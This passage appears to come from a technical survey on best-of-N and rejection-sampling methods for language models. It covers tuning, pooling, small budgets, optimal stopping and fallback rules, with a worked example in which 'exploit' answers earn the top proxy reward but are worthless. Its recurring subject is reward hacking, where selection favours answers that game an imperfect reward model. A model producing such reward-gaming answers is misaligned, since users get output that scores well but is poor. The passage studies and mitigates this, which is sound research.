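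Their model contradicts their description of a large κ as leaving substantial headroom for better answers. The average score is already $\kappa/(\kappa+1)$, so even a perfect search can add only $1/(\kappa+1)$ to the proxy reward.

Their sampler works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ answers and sort their scores from highest to lowest, $r_{(1)}\ge r_{(2)}\ge\dots$
2. Estimate κ from the top $K\approx\sqrt N$ scores with the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values:

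$$\hat\kappa=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}$$

3. Compute $\alpha=1+\hat\kappa/(\hat\kappa+\kappa_0)$, where $\kappa_0$ is usually the median estimate over all prompts.
4. Return one candidate at random, with probability proportional to

$$\Big[1+(\alpha-1)\frac{\hat r(y)}{\beta}\Big]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

As α approaches 1, the weights become exponential and the rule becomes soft best-of-N. At α = 2, the weights are linear in the score, as under χ² regularisation. At small β, the weight is roughly the score raised to the power $1+\kappa_0/\hat\kappa$, which is 2 for a median prompt. An answer scoring 1.0 then gets only about four times the weight of one scoring 0.5, so the rule is quite cautious on a typical prompt. In the three-answer example, no such power gives a true reward above about 0.56, compared with 0.626 for best-of-14.

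Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MATH and parts of MMLU, with three base models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, the same four reward models that Huang and colleagues used, and up to 1,024 samples. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N often lost accuracy at large N, while the pessimistic baseline stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally avoided both problems. It beat every other method on MATH with Mistral-7B and the 2-billion-parameter reward model, matched best-of-N in one combination where κ was small, and matched the pessimistic baseline in another where κ was large. They found a similar pattern on AlpacaFarm, a set of everyday instructions, using a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality. They plot the results as curves and give no table of accuracies, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

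The pessimistic baseline in their paper is also weaker than the method it is named after. Huang and colleagues' sampler excludes answers below a cut-off that it recomputes for every prompt, whereas the baseline uses the weight $1+\hat r/\beta$ and has no cut-off. Dividing that weight by its average, with $\bar r$ for the average score, gives

$$\frac{\beta+\hat r}{\beta+\bar r}=1+\frac{\hat r-\bar r}{\beta+\bar r}$$

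This is the χ² policy with regularisation strength $\beta+\bar r$. The baseline can therefore match only χ² policies whose strength is at least the average score, and it cannot exclude low-scoring answers. In the three-answer example, the average score is 0.532. Even with β close to zero, the baseline has a true reward of only 0.531, whereas the χ² policy itself reaches 0.675 at a strength of 0.032. Another formula that Hsu and colleagues give for the baseline omits the 1, so β cancels and has no effect.

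Their proof includes an offset that makes the probabilities sum to one. Their algorithm rescales the weights instead, which is equivalent only when the weights are exponential. If the experiments followed the printed formulas, the early plateau reflects this baseline and is poor evidence against Huang and colleagues' sampler.

The estimate of κ is also noisy, with a relative error of about $1/\sqrt K$. With the recommended $K$, this is $N^{-1/4}$, or around 38% for 50 samples and 18% for 1,024, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate is unreliable below about 50 samples, although α changes less than κ because it stays between 1 and 2.

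One answer can change the estimate $\hat\kappa$ a lot. In the three-answer example, a batch of 64 with six good answers and no exploit gives an estimate of 0.69. Replacing one of the good answers with an exploit raises it to 1.06. These figures use an exploit score of 0.99 instead of a perfect score, which would make the estimate infinite.

A deeper limitation, which more samples would not fix, is that κ describes only the proxy scores. Two prompts with identical scores get the same α even if the top-scoring answers are worthless on one and excellent on the other. Because $\kappa_0$ is a median, about half the prompts also get steeper weights than is typical, however bad the reward model is. Best-of-Tails can therefore help only to the extent that the shape of the score distribution predicts where the reward model is wrong.

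### Calibrating one setting with HedgeTune

Measuring true quality on a sample of answers gives direct evidence about the reward model's errors. HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, uses such a sample to find the setting at which true quality stops improving. It needs a proxy reward and a true reward for each answer, but no access to the base model's probabilities. The true rewards might come from a stronger model that takes too much compute to run on every candidate.

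For best-of-N, HedgeTune first replaces the proxy scores with ranks $u$ between 0 and 1. The expected true reward is then the average of $r^\star(u)$ weighted by $Nu^{N-1}$. Setting its derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives

$$\int_0^1 r^\star(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

HedgeTune replaces the integral with a sum over the measured answers, solves for $N$ numerically and rounds to a whole number. In the three-answer example, the condition becomes

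$$0.8\ln(0.99)\,0.99^N=0.3\ln(0.9)\,0.9^N$$

The solution is $N=14.4$, which rounds to the correct value of 14.

A zero slope can also mark a minimum. In the "reward grokking" case from the previous section, where the true reward falls before it rises, the solution rounds to N = 17. The true reward there is 0.24, close to the lowest on the curve. Before using the solution, a developer should therefore compare its true reward with the true reward at N = 1 and at a large N.

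For soft best-of-N, HedgeTune keeps the sample size fixed and adjusts β until the average covariance between true reward and proxy rank, within a batch and under the sampler's own weights, is zero. Before that point, favouring higher-ranked candidates more strongly still improves the answer on average. Khalaf and colleagues found this version harder to solve because simple estimates made the calculation unstable. A privacy requirement can also determine β. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) shows that noise added to the scores to protect the people whose judgements trained the reward model also limits reward hacking. This is because choosing the highest noisy score is equivalent to soft best-of-N with β equal to the noise scale.

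Khalaf and colleagues first tested tuning on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, with a reward model they had reversed at the top of its range. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, soft best-of-N with the best β beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10% from roughly 50 samples on.

They then used the synthetic design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with proxy models of 44 million parameters, and flipped a quarter of the training labels in some runs. Using 12,600 stored answers to each of 800 AlpacaFarm prompts, they found that tuning N avoided the decline in true quality. Soft best-of-N with a tuned β reached about the same peak and stayed there. In runs where the proxy consistently disagreed with the true reward, the best setting was to ignore the proxy and return ordinary answers.

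### Calibrating several weights with SLOP

Wang and colleagues extend this idea from one setting to several. Their *sharpened logarithmic opinion pool*, or SLOP, combines language models and reward models by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to its own power:

$$\pi(y)\propto\prod_i p_i(y)^{\omega_i}$$

A reward model enters the product as $\exp(\hat r)$. The sampler draws candidates from the base model $p_1$ and picks among them with softmax weights. These weights use $\omega_1 - 1$ instead of $\omega_1$ because the candidates already follow $p_1$. With one reward model and $\omega_1=1$, the rule is soft best-of-N with $\beta=1/\omega_2$.

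The calibration procedure has four steps:

1. Draw up to $n$ answers to each of a few hundred prompts and measure their true rewards.
2. Record the score that every model in the pool gives to every answer.
3. Start with all weights at 1 and compute the average true reward that the sampler would achieve on these answers.
4. Adjust the weights repeatedly in the direction that raises this average, with an optional penalty on large weights.

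The weights can be negative, so calibration can turn a misleading reward model into a useful one. Wang and colleagues showed this on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, using a model that reads images and an artificial reward model whose accuracy they controlled. They calibrated on 200 questions and tested on 4,041 others. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, and accuracy rose because the answers it scored highest were usually wrong. A version restricted to positive weights, which Wang and colleagues describe as essentially HedgeTune, could only ignore the reward model, which left accuracy at the base model's 63.4%.

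The GSM8K experiment pooled four small language models and used the probability each model gave an answer as that model's score. It used 200 problems for calibration and 1,119 others for testing. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for 20 to 200 samples. The best-of-N column shows results for whichever scorer performed best, and the SLOP column shows results for choosing the candidate with the highest weight.

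| Base model | One draw | Best-of-N | SLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

SLOP adds one to three points over best-of-N with the weaker base models and nothing with the strongest. Much of that gain comes from using Phi-3.5-mini as a judge. With Gemma as the base model, for instance, calibration gave Phi a weight of 34 and Gemma almost none. A developer with access to Phi could get 81.5% from a single Phi answer, compared with 62.8% from selecting among up to 200 Gemma answers.

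Pooling helps more when the scoring models make different mistakes. In a simplified model by Wang and colleagues, the margin by which each scorer rates the right answer above the wrong one follows a bell curve. If the margin has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a single scorer is right 84% of the time, and four independent scorers together are right 98% of the time. If the scorers have a correlation of 0.5, four together are right 90% of the time, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 92%. The same limit applies to graders that tend to miss the same errors, like those in NVIDIA's olympiad system.

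### When the prompts change

Calibration relies on future prompts resembling the ones used for tuning. In the three-answer example, a mismatch can lower the true reward slightly or severely, depending on its direction. Suppose a developer tunes on the original prompt and chooses N = 14. On the previous section's second prompt, where exploits are ten times rarer, N = 14 has a true reward of 0.72, slightly below the best possible 0.765. If exploits are instead ten times more common and replace ordinary answers, N = 14 has a true reward of only 0.17, while a single draw would have 0.48. The χ² policy with its tuned β of 0.032 does no better, at 0.14. A developer who expects the prompts to change should therefore use fewer samples or a larger β than the values chosen by calibration.

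Wang and colleagues did not test such a change, since their calibration and test questions came from the same benchmarks. Testing it matters more when weights can be negative, because a reward model that misleads on one task may be reliable on another, where a negative weight would favour the answers it scores lowest.

The caution experiments come closest to a test, because they apply a predictor trained on GSM8K to other benchmarks. The penalty still helped there, but the best balance between penalty and score changed. Ranking answers by the two combined worked better on GSM8K than ranking by either alone, but on BIG-Bench Hard at N = 512 the combination was right half as often as the penalty alone. A developer would have needed some BIG-Bench Hard answers of known quality to discover this.

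## What a small number of samples can do

Tuning N or β is useful only if the sampler can draw enough candidates to carry out the chosen setting. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, put practical values of N between 4 and 128, far below the thousands that several of the earlier guarantees require. With so few candidates, there may be no good answer among them. Even if there is one, the sampler may return answers in different proportions from its target distribution. Constants estimated from the candidates, such as $Z$ or λ, may also be badly wrong.

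### Whether a good answer turns up

In the three-answer example, a batch of four contains an answer that scores higher than an ordinary one only 34% of the time, compared with 81% for a batch of 16. Some of those batches contain an exploit but no good answer, so the chance that a batch contains a good answer is slightly lower, at 31% for four samples and 78% for 16.

A perfect selector, one that could see true quality, would return a good answer whenever the samples included one. In the table, the amount by which it falls below 0.8, the value of always returning the good answer, is the loss from drawing too few samples. The amount by which best-of-N falls below the perfect selector is the loss caused by the reward model.

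| N | True reward of a perfect selector | True reward of best-of-N | Loss from too few draws | Loss from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.594 | 0.572 | 0.206 | 0.023 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 0.626 | 0.066 | 0.108 |

With four samples, about 90% of the shortfall occurs because none of the samples is a good answer, so a better reward model would barely help. With 16 samples, more of the shortfall comes from the reward model failing to pick a good answer that was sampled.

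Some loss of the first kind is unavoidable with few draws. Huang and colleagues give a lower bound of order $1/N$ for every method that uses fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$ draws, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error. The bound holds even though the comparison policy has good average coverage and the method can use the base model's probability for each answer it draws.

A simpler construction shows where the $1/N$ comes from. Suppose one base-model answer in 1,024 is excellent and worth 1, and all others are worth 0. The comparison policy returns an excellent answer one time in 16. Its coverage coefficient is only 4.9, but a batch of 16 base-model samples contains an excellent answer at most one time in 64. Even with a perfect reward model, the regret is at least 1/16 − 1/64 ≈ 0.047. For general $N$, giving excellent answers a base probability of $1/(4N^2)$ and a comparison probability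 of $1/N$ makes the regret at least $3/(4N)$.

### How many draws it takes to imitate a distribution

Suppose the developer wants the returned answer to follow a chosen target distribution. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) asked how many base-model draws a selection rule needs to get within total variation distance ε of the target. The number depends on what is known about the density ratio $w$ of the target to the base model.

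They measure the gap between the two distributions with an *f-divergence*, the average of $f(w)$ under the base model for some convex function $f$. KL and χ² are both of this type. If $D_f$ is the divergence and $f'$ the derivative of $f$, then a sufficient number of draws is

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{1-\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\;(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{4D_f}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

with a minimum of two. The sampler behind this bound discards every answer whose density ratio exceeds some threshold and runs ordinary rejection sampling on the rest. A finite divergence limits how much of the target's probability can lie above the threshold, provided that $f'$ grows without limit.

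The guarantee is weaker when $f'$ grows more slowly. For χ², $f'$ grows linearly, and the number of draws is of order $C/\varepsilon$ up to a logarithmic factor, where $C$ is the average coverage coefficient. For KL, $f'$ grows logarithmically, so the number of draws is exponential in $\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon$. The table applies the bounds to the KL-regularised target in the three-answer example at β = 0.1, with ε = 0.1.

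| What is known about the target | Value | Draws that are guaranteed to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | 35.4 | 82 |
| Average coverage coefficient | 14.7 | about 1,800 |
| KL divergence | 1.63 nats | about $10^{29}$ |

All three rows describe the same target, so 82 draws are enough however little the developer knows about it. The last figure is so large because a small part of the target's probability could lie on answers that the base model produces once in $10^{29}$ draws, and the developer couldn't tell this from the KL divergence.

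Block and Polyanskiy also proved that these bounds are nearly tight in the worst case. The limit of $N$ on best-of-N's density ratios applies to every selection rule, so every rule misses the target by at least $\mathcal E_N$, the target probability in excess of $N$ times the base model's probability. In their worst-case example, the base model gives some set of answers a probability of $\varepsilon/N$ and the target gives it $2\varepsilon$. Any rule that selects from $N$ samples returns an answer in that set with probability at most $\varepsilon$.

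Under the target distribution at β = 0.1, 35% of responses are exploits, but only 15% of batches of 16 contain one. Any rule that selects from 16 draws therefore returns an exploit at most 15% of the time, so it is at least 0.2 from the target in total variation. Here the gap benefits the user, because it means fewer exploits.

### Failures and the cap

A sampler that accepts or rejects each candidate separately can reach the end of its budget with nothing accepted. If the largest density ratio is $M$, each draw is accepted with probability $1/M$, and the chance of failure is

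$$\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)^N\ \le\ e^{-N/M}$$

Keeping failures below a fraction δ therefore takes about $M\log(1/\delta)$ draws. This number grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks, so making δ much smaller adds few draws. Rohatgi and colleagues run a separate rejection sampler at each of the $H$ steps of an answer and divide a total error allowance of $\varepsilon$ equally among them, so each step gets $\varepsilon/H$. With $M=2$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, a one-step answer needs about nine draws, and a 500-step answer needs about 22 draws per step.

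At β = 0.1, the exact sampler in the three-answer example accepts every exploit, 13.5% of good answers and 0.7% of ordinary ones, or 2.8% of all draws. With a budget of 16 draws, it fails to accept any answer 63% of the time. Reducing that failure rate to 1% would take 161 draws. Accepted answers follow the target distribution exactly, but after a failure, a separate fallback rule determines what the user receives.

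The obvious remedy is to replace $M$ in the acceptance probability with a smaller number, and to accept an answer with certainty when its ratio exceeds that cap:

$$a(y)=\min\left\{\frac{w(y)}{M},\,1\right\}$$

This raises the acceptance probability of every answer that was not already certain to be accepted, so the accepted answers no longer follow the target. *Uniform Race* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a larger threshold clips fewer ratios but makes the sampler more likely to run out of draws. The table shows this trade-off for β = 0.1 and N = 16. Its last two columns cover only accepted answers.

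| Cap M | Draws accepted | Chance of failure | Exploits | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35.4 (exact) | 2.8% | 63% | 0.354 | 0.452 |
| 20 | 4.2% | 50% | 0.236 | 0.535 |
| 10 | 7.5% | 29% | 0.134 | 0.606 |
| 5 | 13.9% | 9% | 0.072 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 20.7% | 2% | 0.048 | 0.606 |

Lowering the cap to 10 cuts failures from 63% to 29% and raises the true reward of the accepted answers from 0.452 to 0.606. The bias from clipping helps here because the clipped answers are the exploits. The cap was meant only to save draws, but it also acts as a form of pessimism. The benefit peaks at a cap of 4.8, which is the density ratio of a good answer. Below that, the sampler also clips good answers, and ordinary ones replace them.

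If the top-scoring answer were excellent instead of worthless, the same cap would lower the true reward from 0.806 with exact sampling to 0.740 at $M=10$. Block and Polyanskiy's sampler instead discards answers above the cap. With a cap of 10, it never returns the top-scoring answer, so the true reward is 0.70 whether that answer is worthless or excellent.

### The best acceptance rule for a given budget

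Clipping might seem a crude way to save draws, but Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, proved that nothing does better at imitating the target. They worked on image generators, where a second network estimates the density ratio of real images to generated ones. Their question was which acceptance rule brings the accepted outputs closest to the target if the sampler may use at most $K$ draws on average per accepted output. For every f-divergence from the target to the accepted distribution, the answer is

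$$a(y)=\min\left\{\frac{c_K\,w(y)}{M},\,1\right\}$$

where $M$ is the true maximum ratio and $c_K\ge1$ is set so that the sampler accepts one draw in $K$. This is the clipped rule with a cap of $M/c_K$. Verine and colleagues note that earlier work had used it as a natural approximation, without a proof that it was optimal.

The cap of 10 in the example corresponds to $K=13.4$, and the accepted answers are 0.22 from the target in total variation. An alternative with the same acceptance rate is to run the exact rule but occasionally accept a draw regardless of its score. Its output is a blend of 36% target and 64% base model, which is 0.44 from the target, twice as far. Verine and colleagues guarantee that a budget of $K$ removes at least a fraction $(K-1)/M$ of any f-divergence between target and base model. This is because the blend achieves that much, and the optimal rule is at least as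 close to the target.

The budget $K$ is an average, so a language model sampler with a hard limit of 16 draws still fails 29% of the time at $K=13.4$. The rule is optimal for reproducing the target, but that is worth doing only if the target is good. The target is not in doubt in *Jackpot* (2026), which applies the rule to individual tokens in reinforcement learning to bring text sampled from one distribution closer to the distribution that training needs.

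### Noisy constants

The clipped rule needs actual density ratios, which contain the constant $Z$. This constant cancels in exact rejection sampling, but applying a cap of 10 requires finding the score at which the ratio reaches 10, and that depends on $Z$. The usual estimate of $Z$ is the average of $\exp(\hat r(y)/\beta)$ over a batch. Its relative standard error is $\sqrt{(C-1)/N}$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the target. For β = 0.1 and 16 draws, the relative standard error is 0.92, so the typical error is nearly as large as $Z$. Reducing it to 10% would take about 1,400 draws.

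*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) gives the number of draws generally needed for a relative error ε as about $C_\infty/\varepsilon^2$, where $C_\infty$ is the largest density ratio. This is consistent with the standard error, because $C$ is never larger than $C_\infty$. For small ε, estimating the constant takes far more draws than the accept-or-reject stage, which needs $C_\infty\log(1/\delta)$.

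A single exploit in the first batch can change how the sampler behaves. In the table, the sampler uses 16 draws to estimate its constant and up to 16 new ones to find an answer. The table compares the KL-regularised target at β = 0.1, capped at 10, with Inference-Time Pessimism at β = 0.032, which estimates λ instead of $Z$. The true rewards are those of accepted answers.

| First batch | Failure, capped KL | True reward, capped KL | Failure, χ² | True reward, χ² |
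|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ordinary, 1 good | 10% | 0.65 | 23% | 0.63 |
| 14 ordinary, 1 good, 1 exploit | 58% | 0.49 | 44% | 0.64 |
| Constant known exactly | 29% | 0.61 | 35% | 0.675 |

The exploit multiplies the estimate of $Z$ by five, because its exponential weight is 148 times that of an ordinary answer. The intended cap of 10 then works like a cap of 27. In the χ² sampler, the same exploit moves λ from 0.49 to 0.64, because linear weights are less sensitive to one extreme score. This change makes failures more common but hardly affects the quality of accepted answers.

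Splitting a small budget between estimation and selection leaves few samples for each. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same candidates for both steps, although their algorithm calls for a fresh set. A developer can also avoid estimating $Z$ by fixing the cap as a score. In the example, a cap of 10 is the same as accepting everything that scores above 0.874. But a fixed score corresponds to a different density ratio on every prompt, so the developer no longer knows how far the sampler can move from the base model.

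### Moving draws to the prompts that need them

Prompts differ in how much they gain from extra samples, so giving each prompt the same N wastes some samples. Raman, Asi and Kale (2026), in *AdaBoN*, illustrate this with two prompts and a budget of 50 samples. Each sample has a 95% chance of being acceptable on the first prompt and a 5% chance on the second. With 25 samples each, the expected number of prompts with an acceptable answer is 1.72. Taking ten samples for each prompt first, then giving the other 30 to whichever prompt still has no acceptable answer, raises the expected number to 1.87.

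With real-valued scores, their method works in three steps:

1. Draw the same number of answers for every prompt in a batch, and fit a smooth curve to each prompt's scores.
2. Use the curves to estimate how much the best score on each prompt would rise with one more draw, two more draws and so on.
3. Assign the remaining draws one at a time to the prompt with the largest estimated gain.

The one-at-a-time rule is optimal when the curves are accurate, because each extra draw raises the expected maximum by less than the one before. All the draws in each round can run in parallel, so the user waits for only two rounds of generation.

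Raman and colleagues tested this on batches of five prompts with an average of 120 draws per prompt, 90 of them in the first round. They added up the best score for each prompt in a batch and compared that total with the total from giving every prompt 120 draws. The median win rate over batches ranged from 54% to 62% across 12 pairings of language and reward models on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. The method performed comparably to an equal split of a budget about 20% larger, and its advantage grew as batch size increased to 20 prompts.

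This saving is modest, and the experiments used at least 80 draws per prompt, so they provide little evidence about very small budgets. With four draws per prompt, there would be almost no data to fit a curve to. Raman and colleagues warn that the curve-fitting may not work for reward models that give only a few distinct scores.

### Abandoning weak answers early

A half-written answer takes less compute than a finished one, but a count of samples treats them the same. Sun and colleagues' *speculative rejection* starts far more answers than the hardware could complete, as many as 5,000 in one batch. When the GPU is about to run out of memory, the method scores the unfinished answers with the reward model and drops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores. It repeats this whenever memory runs short, then returns the highest-scoring finished answer.

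The method depends on early scores predicting final ones. For one prompt, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers and scored each after 256 tokens. Stopping every answer whose score at that point was lower than the eventual winner's would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. That figure relies on hindsight, because the winner isn't known until the answers are finished.

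In tests with Llama-3-8B as the base model, speculative rejection on one processor reached a reward that best-of-N needed between 16 and 32 processors to match. GPT-4-Turbo then compared these answers with those from best-of-120, which fits on one processor.

| Base model | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.4% | 55.5% |

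The gain is smallest for the instruction-tuned model because its answers are shorter, which leaves fewer chances to drop candidates partway through. Results on Mistral-7B were worse than with full best-of-3,840. Reward models are trained on finished answers, so a proof that starts awkwardly but ends well can be dropped before its strengths appear. Sun and colleagues expect early scores to be more informative on some prompts than others, and suggest adjusting the dropped fraction for each prompt.

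### Knowing when to stop

A sampler that draws answers one at a time can stop as soon as further searching is no longer worth its cost. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as Pandora's box, a classic problem in which each box costs $c$ to open and contains a random prize. When the distribution of prizes is known, the best rule compares each prize with a *fair cap* τ, defined by

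$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ \hat r(y)-\tau\}\big]=c$$

When the best score so far is τ, the expected improvement from one more draw is just enough to justify drawing again. The optimal rule is to stop at the first answer that scores τ or more.

If each draw carries a penalty of 0.005 points of reward in the three-answer example, τ is 0.77, so the sampler stops at the first answer that scores higher than an ordinary one. With a limit of 16 draws, it uses 8.1 on average and has a true reward of 0.679. Best-of-16 uses about twice as many draws and has a true reward of 0.626. Its proxy reward is slightly higher, but the extra draws make it select exploits over good answers more often.

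The advantage disappears when the penalty per draw is small. At a penalty of 0.001, τ rises to 0.9, above the score of a good answer. Without a limit on draws, the sampler then continues until it finds an exploit, which takes 100 draws on average and leaves a true reward of zero. The rule is optimal for proxy reward minus the penalty for draws, so every error in the proxy carries over to the rule.

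In practice the distribution of scores is unknown, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate its upper tail while sampling. They compute an upper confidence bound on τ and stop once the best score exceeds that bound, which guards against stopping too early. They tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models, replaying 960 stored answers per prompt in 100 random orders. It matched the quality of best-of-N with 15–35% fewer draws, and the savings were largest at the strictest quality targets. At an equal average number of draws, it won more than 54% of comparisons at most of the costs they tried.

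Those tests, like the tests of AdaBoN, measure quality by the reward model's score, so neither experiment can show whether the skipped draws would have made the answers better or worse for a reader. The method saves computation, but drawing candidates one at a time takes longer than generating them all in parallel.

### Answers the base model almost never gives

None of these methods makes a rare answer common, since $N$ draws multiply its probability by at most $N$. If an answer comes up once in a million draws, 16 samples give a 0.0016% chance of getting it, and the 5,000 responses that speculative rejection starts give a 0.5% chance. A 50% chance requires about 693,000 draws. If the base model never gives the answer, no number of draws will produce it.

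The way around this limit is to change the distribution that candidates come from. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) analyses a form of rejection sampling in which each new answer can come from a different distribution, chosen based on the earlier answers. For instance, the software might show the model its best attempt so far and ask for an improvement. If that raised the probability of the one-in-a-million answer to 1%, 15 further draws would find it 14% of the time. But the answer would then be far more than $N$ times as likely as under the base model, so best-of-N's limit on rare harmful answers would no longer hold.

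## What to return when no candidate passes

When a sampler uses up its budget without accepting anything, a fallback rule determines what the user gets. With a strict test and few draws, this rule can matter more than the test. In the three-answer example, the exact sampler for the KL-regularised target at β = 0.1 accepts none of its 16 draws 63% of the time, so the fallback rule supplies most of the answers.

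### Random tests and fixed thresholds

Rejection sampling accepts each answer $y$ at random with probability $a(y)$, so it sometimes accepts an ordinary answer and rejects a good one. At β = 0.1, it rejects good answers 86% of the time. A fixed threshold makes the test deterministic, so the sampler accepts every answer that scores at or above the threshold and rejects the rest.

When a sampler with a fixed threshold returns nothing, no candidate scored high enough, whereas a random acceptance test may have rejected good candidates by chance. In the example, 74% of the batches that fail the random test contain at least one good answer that the sampler scored and discarded, so it can make sense to choose from the rejected candidates. Doing the same after a fixed threshold gives the user an answer that the developer had already ruled out.

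### A fresh draw from the base model

Inference-Time Pessimism, the sampler of Huang and colleagues, returns one more base-model draw after $N$ rejections. If $p$ is the average acceptance probability of a draw, the sampler fails with probability $q=(1-p)^N$. The extra answer is independent of the tested ones. If accepted answers follow the target $\pi$, the user's answer therefore follows a mixture of the target and the base model:

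$$\hat\pi(y)=(1-q)\,\pi(y)+q\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The expected true reward is the same weighted average. KL divergence is convex, which means that a mixture's divergence is never more than the average of its parts' divergences. The base model's divergence from itself is zero, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le(1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.37 × 1.63 = 0.60 nats, and the exact divergence is 0.33. A fresh draw is a cautious fallback because every failure moves the output back towards the base model. The extra draw raises the limit on any answer's density ratio only from $N$ to $N+1$.

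### Going back to a rejected candidate

A developer can avoid the extra draw by returning the last of the $N$ rejected candidates. If the first $N-1$ candidates fail, the sampler then returns the $N$th whether or not it passes, so testing it makes no difference. This rule is identical to the fresh-draw rule with a budget of $N-1$.

Returning a randomly chosen rejected candidate gives the same distribution again. Once all $N$ have failed, each of them independently follows

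$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(1-a(y))}{1-p}$$

so it doesn't matter which one the sampler picks without looking at the scores. The factor $1-a(y)$ is smaller for higher scores, so a rejected candidate tends to score slightly lower than a fresh draw. In the example, 92% of rejected answers are ordinary, 8% are good and none are exploits.

Returning the highest-scoring rejected candidate favors high scores much more strongly. If $q$ is the probability that no candidate passes, the output becomes a mixture of the target, with weight $1-q$, and best-of-N applied to the rejected answers, with weight $q$. When failures are common, most users therefore get best-of-N outputs, whatever β the developer chose.

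The table compares the fallback rules at β = 0.1 with a budget of 16. The last column gives the true reward if the top-scoring answer is excellent instead of worthless. For refusals, the true reward covers only the prompts that get an answer.

| After 16 rejections | Prompts answered | Top-scoring answers | True reward | True reward if the top answer is excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh base-model draw | 100% | 0.137 | 0.496 | 0.633 |
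| Last or random rejected candidate | 100% | 0.130 | 0.498 | 0.628 |
| Highest-scoring rejected candidate | 100% | 0.130 | 0.622 | 0.752 |
| Keep drawing until one passes | 100% | 0.354 | 0.452 | 0.806 |
| Refuse | 37% | 0.354 | 0.452 | 0.806 |

Returning the highest-scoring rejected candidate does best in the fourth column because of how this example is set up. The exploit has the maximum possible score, so the sampler always accepts it, and a batch can fail only if it contains no exploits. If the developer had assumed a maximum score of 1.1 instead of 1.0, the sampler would accept an exploit only 37% of the time, and this fallback would return an exploit after about one failure in ten. The fallback also gains nothing over ordinary best-of-16, which has a true reward of 0.626.

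The poor result for refusals is also specific to this example. At β = 0.1, the accepted answers are worse on average than a single base-model draw, so refusing when no candidate passes withholds the better answers and returns the worse ones. The accepted answers are better if the top answer is excellent, or if the developer uses the χ² policy at β = 0.032, even with a worthless exploit. With 16 draws, the χ² sampler answers 65% of prompts, with an average true reward of 0.675. Answering the remaining prompts with fresh draws lowers the average to 0.622, and answering them with the highest-scoring rejected candidates lowers it to 0.663.

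Fallback rules with the same budget return the same accepted answers, so a developer choosing between them only needs to compare the value of what the user gets after a failure. At β = 0.1, this value is 0.522 for a fresh draw and 0.721 for the highest-scoring rejected candidate. A refusal is the better choice only if it is worth more to the user than those amounts.

### Drawing until one passes

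Another option is to drop the budget and keep sampling until a candidate passes. With the random test, this is exact rejection sampling, which takes 35 draws on average here. With a fixed score threshold, it is the rewind-and-repeat rule of Beirami and colleagues.

The number of draws also reveals how far rewind-and-repeat has moved from the base model. The divergence is $\log(1/w)$, but the developer usually doesn't know $w$, the fraction of base-model answers that reach the threshold. Beirami and colleagues proved that if the sampler stops at draw $K$, an unbiased estimate of the divergence is

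$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{K-1}$$

with a value of zero when $K=1$. The term $1/j$ appears only if the first $j$ draws all fail, which has probability $(1-w)^j$. The average of the sum is therefore $\sum_j(1-w)^j/j$, the standard series for $\log(1/w)$. With a threshold of 0.8 in the three-answer example, the true divergence is 2.30 nats. A run that stops at the tenth draw gives an estimate of 2.83 and one that stops immediately gives zero, so a developer needs to average over many runs.

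If the base model almost never reaches the threshold, the procedure runs for a very long time. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) reduces the number of draws by first adapting the model to produce more answers that pass. An answer passes if it meets a hard constraint, such as including particular words or ending a story on a positive note. The ideal target $g$ is the base model restricted to answers that satisfy the constraint. The paper proves that a token-by-token model cannot, in general, match $g$ exactly, so a rejection step is still needed after fine-tuning to enforce the constraint.

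The quality of the adapted model $a'$ determines both the cost and the accuracy of this procedure. If a fraction $p'$ of its answers pass, and $g'$ is the distribution of those that do, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,a')=\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,g')+\log\frac1{p'}$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so both are small when the divergence on the left is small. If that divergence is 0.5 nats, at least 60% of draws pass. But adaptation can't make the constraint a better measure of quality, and every answer that games the constraint still passes.

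### Why a threshold lets exploits through

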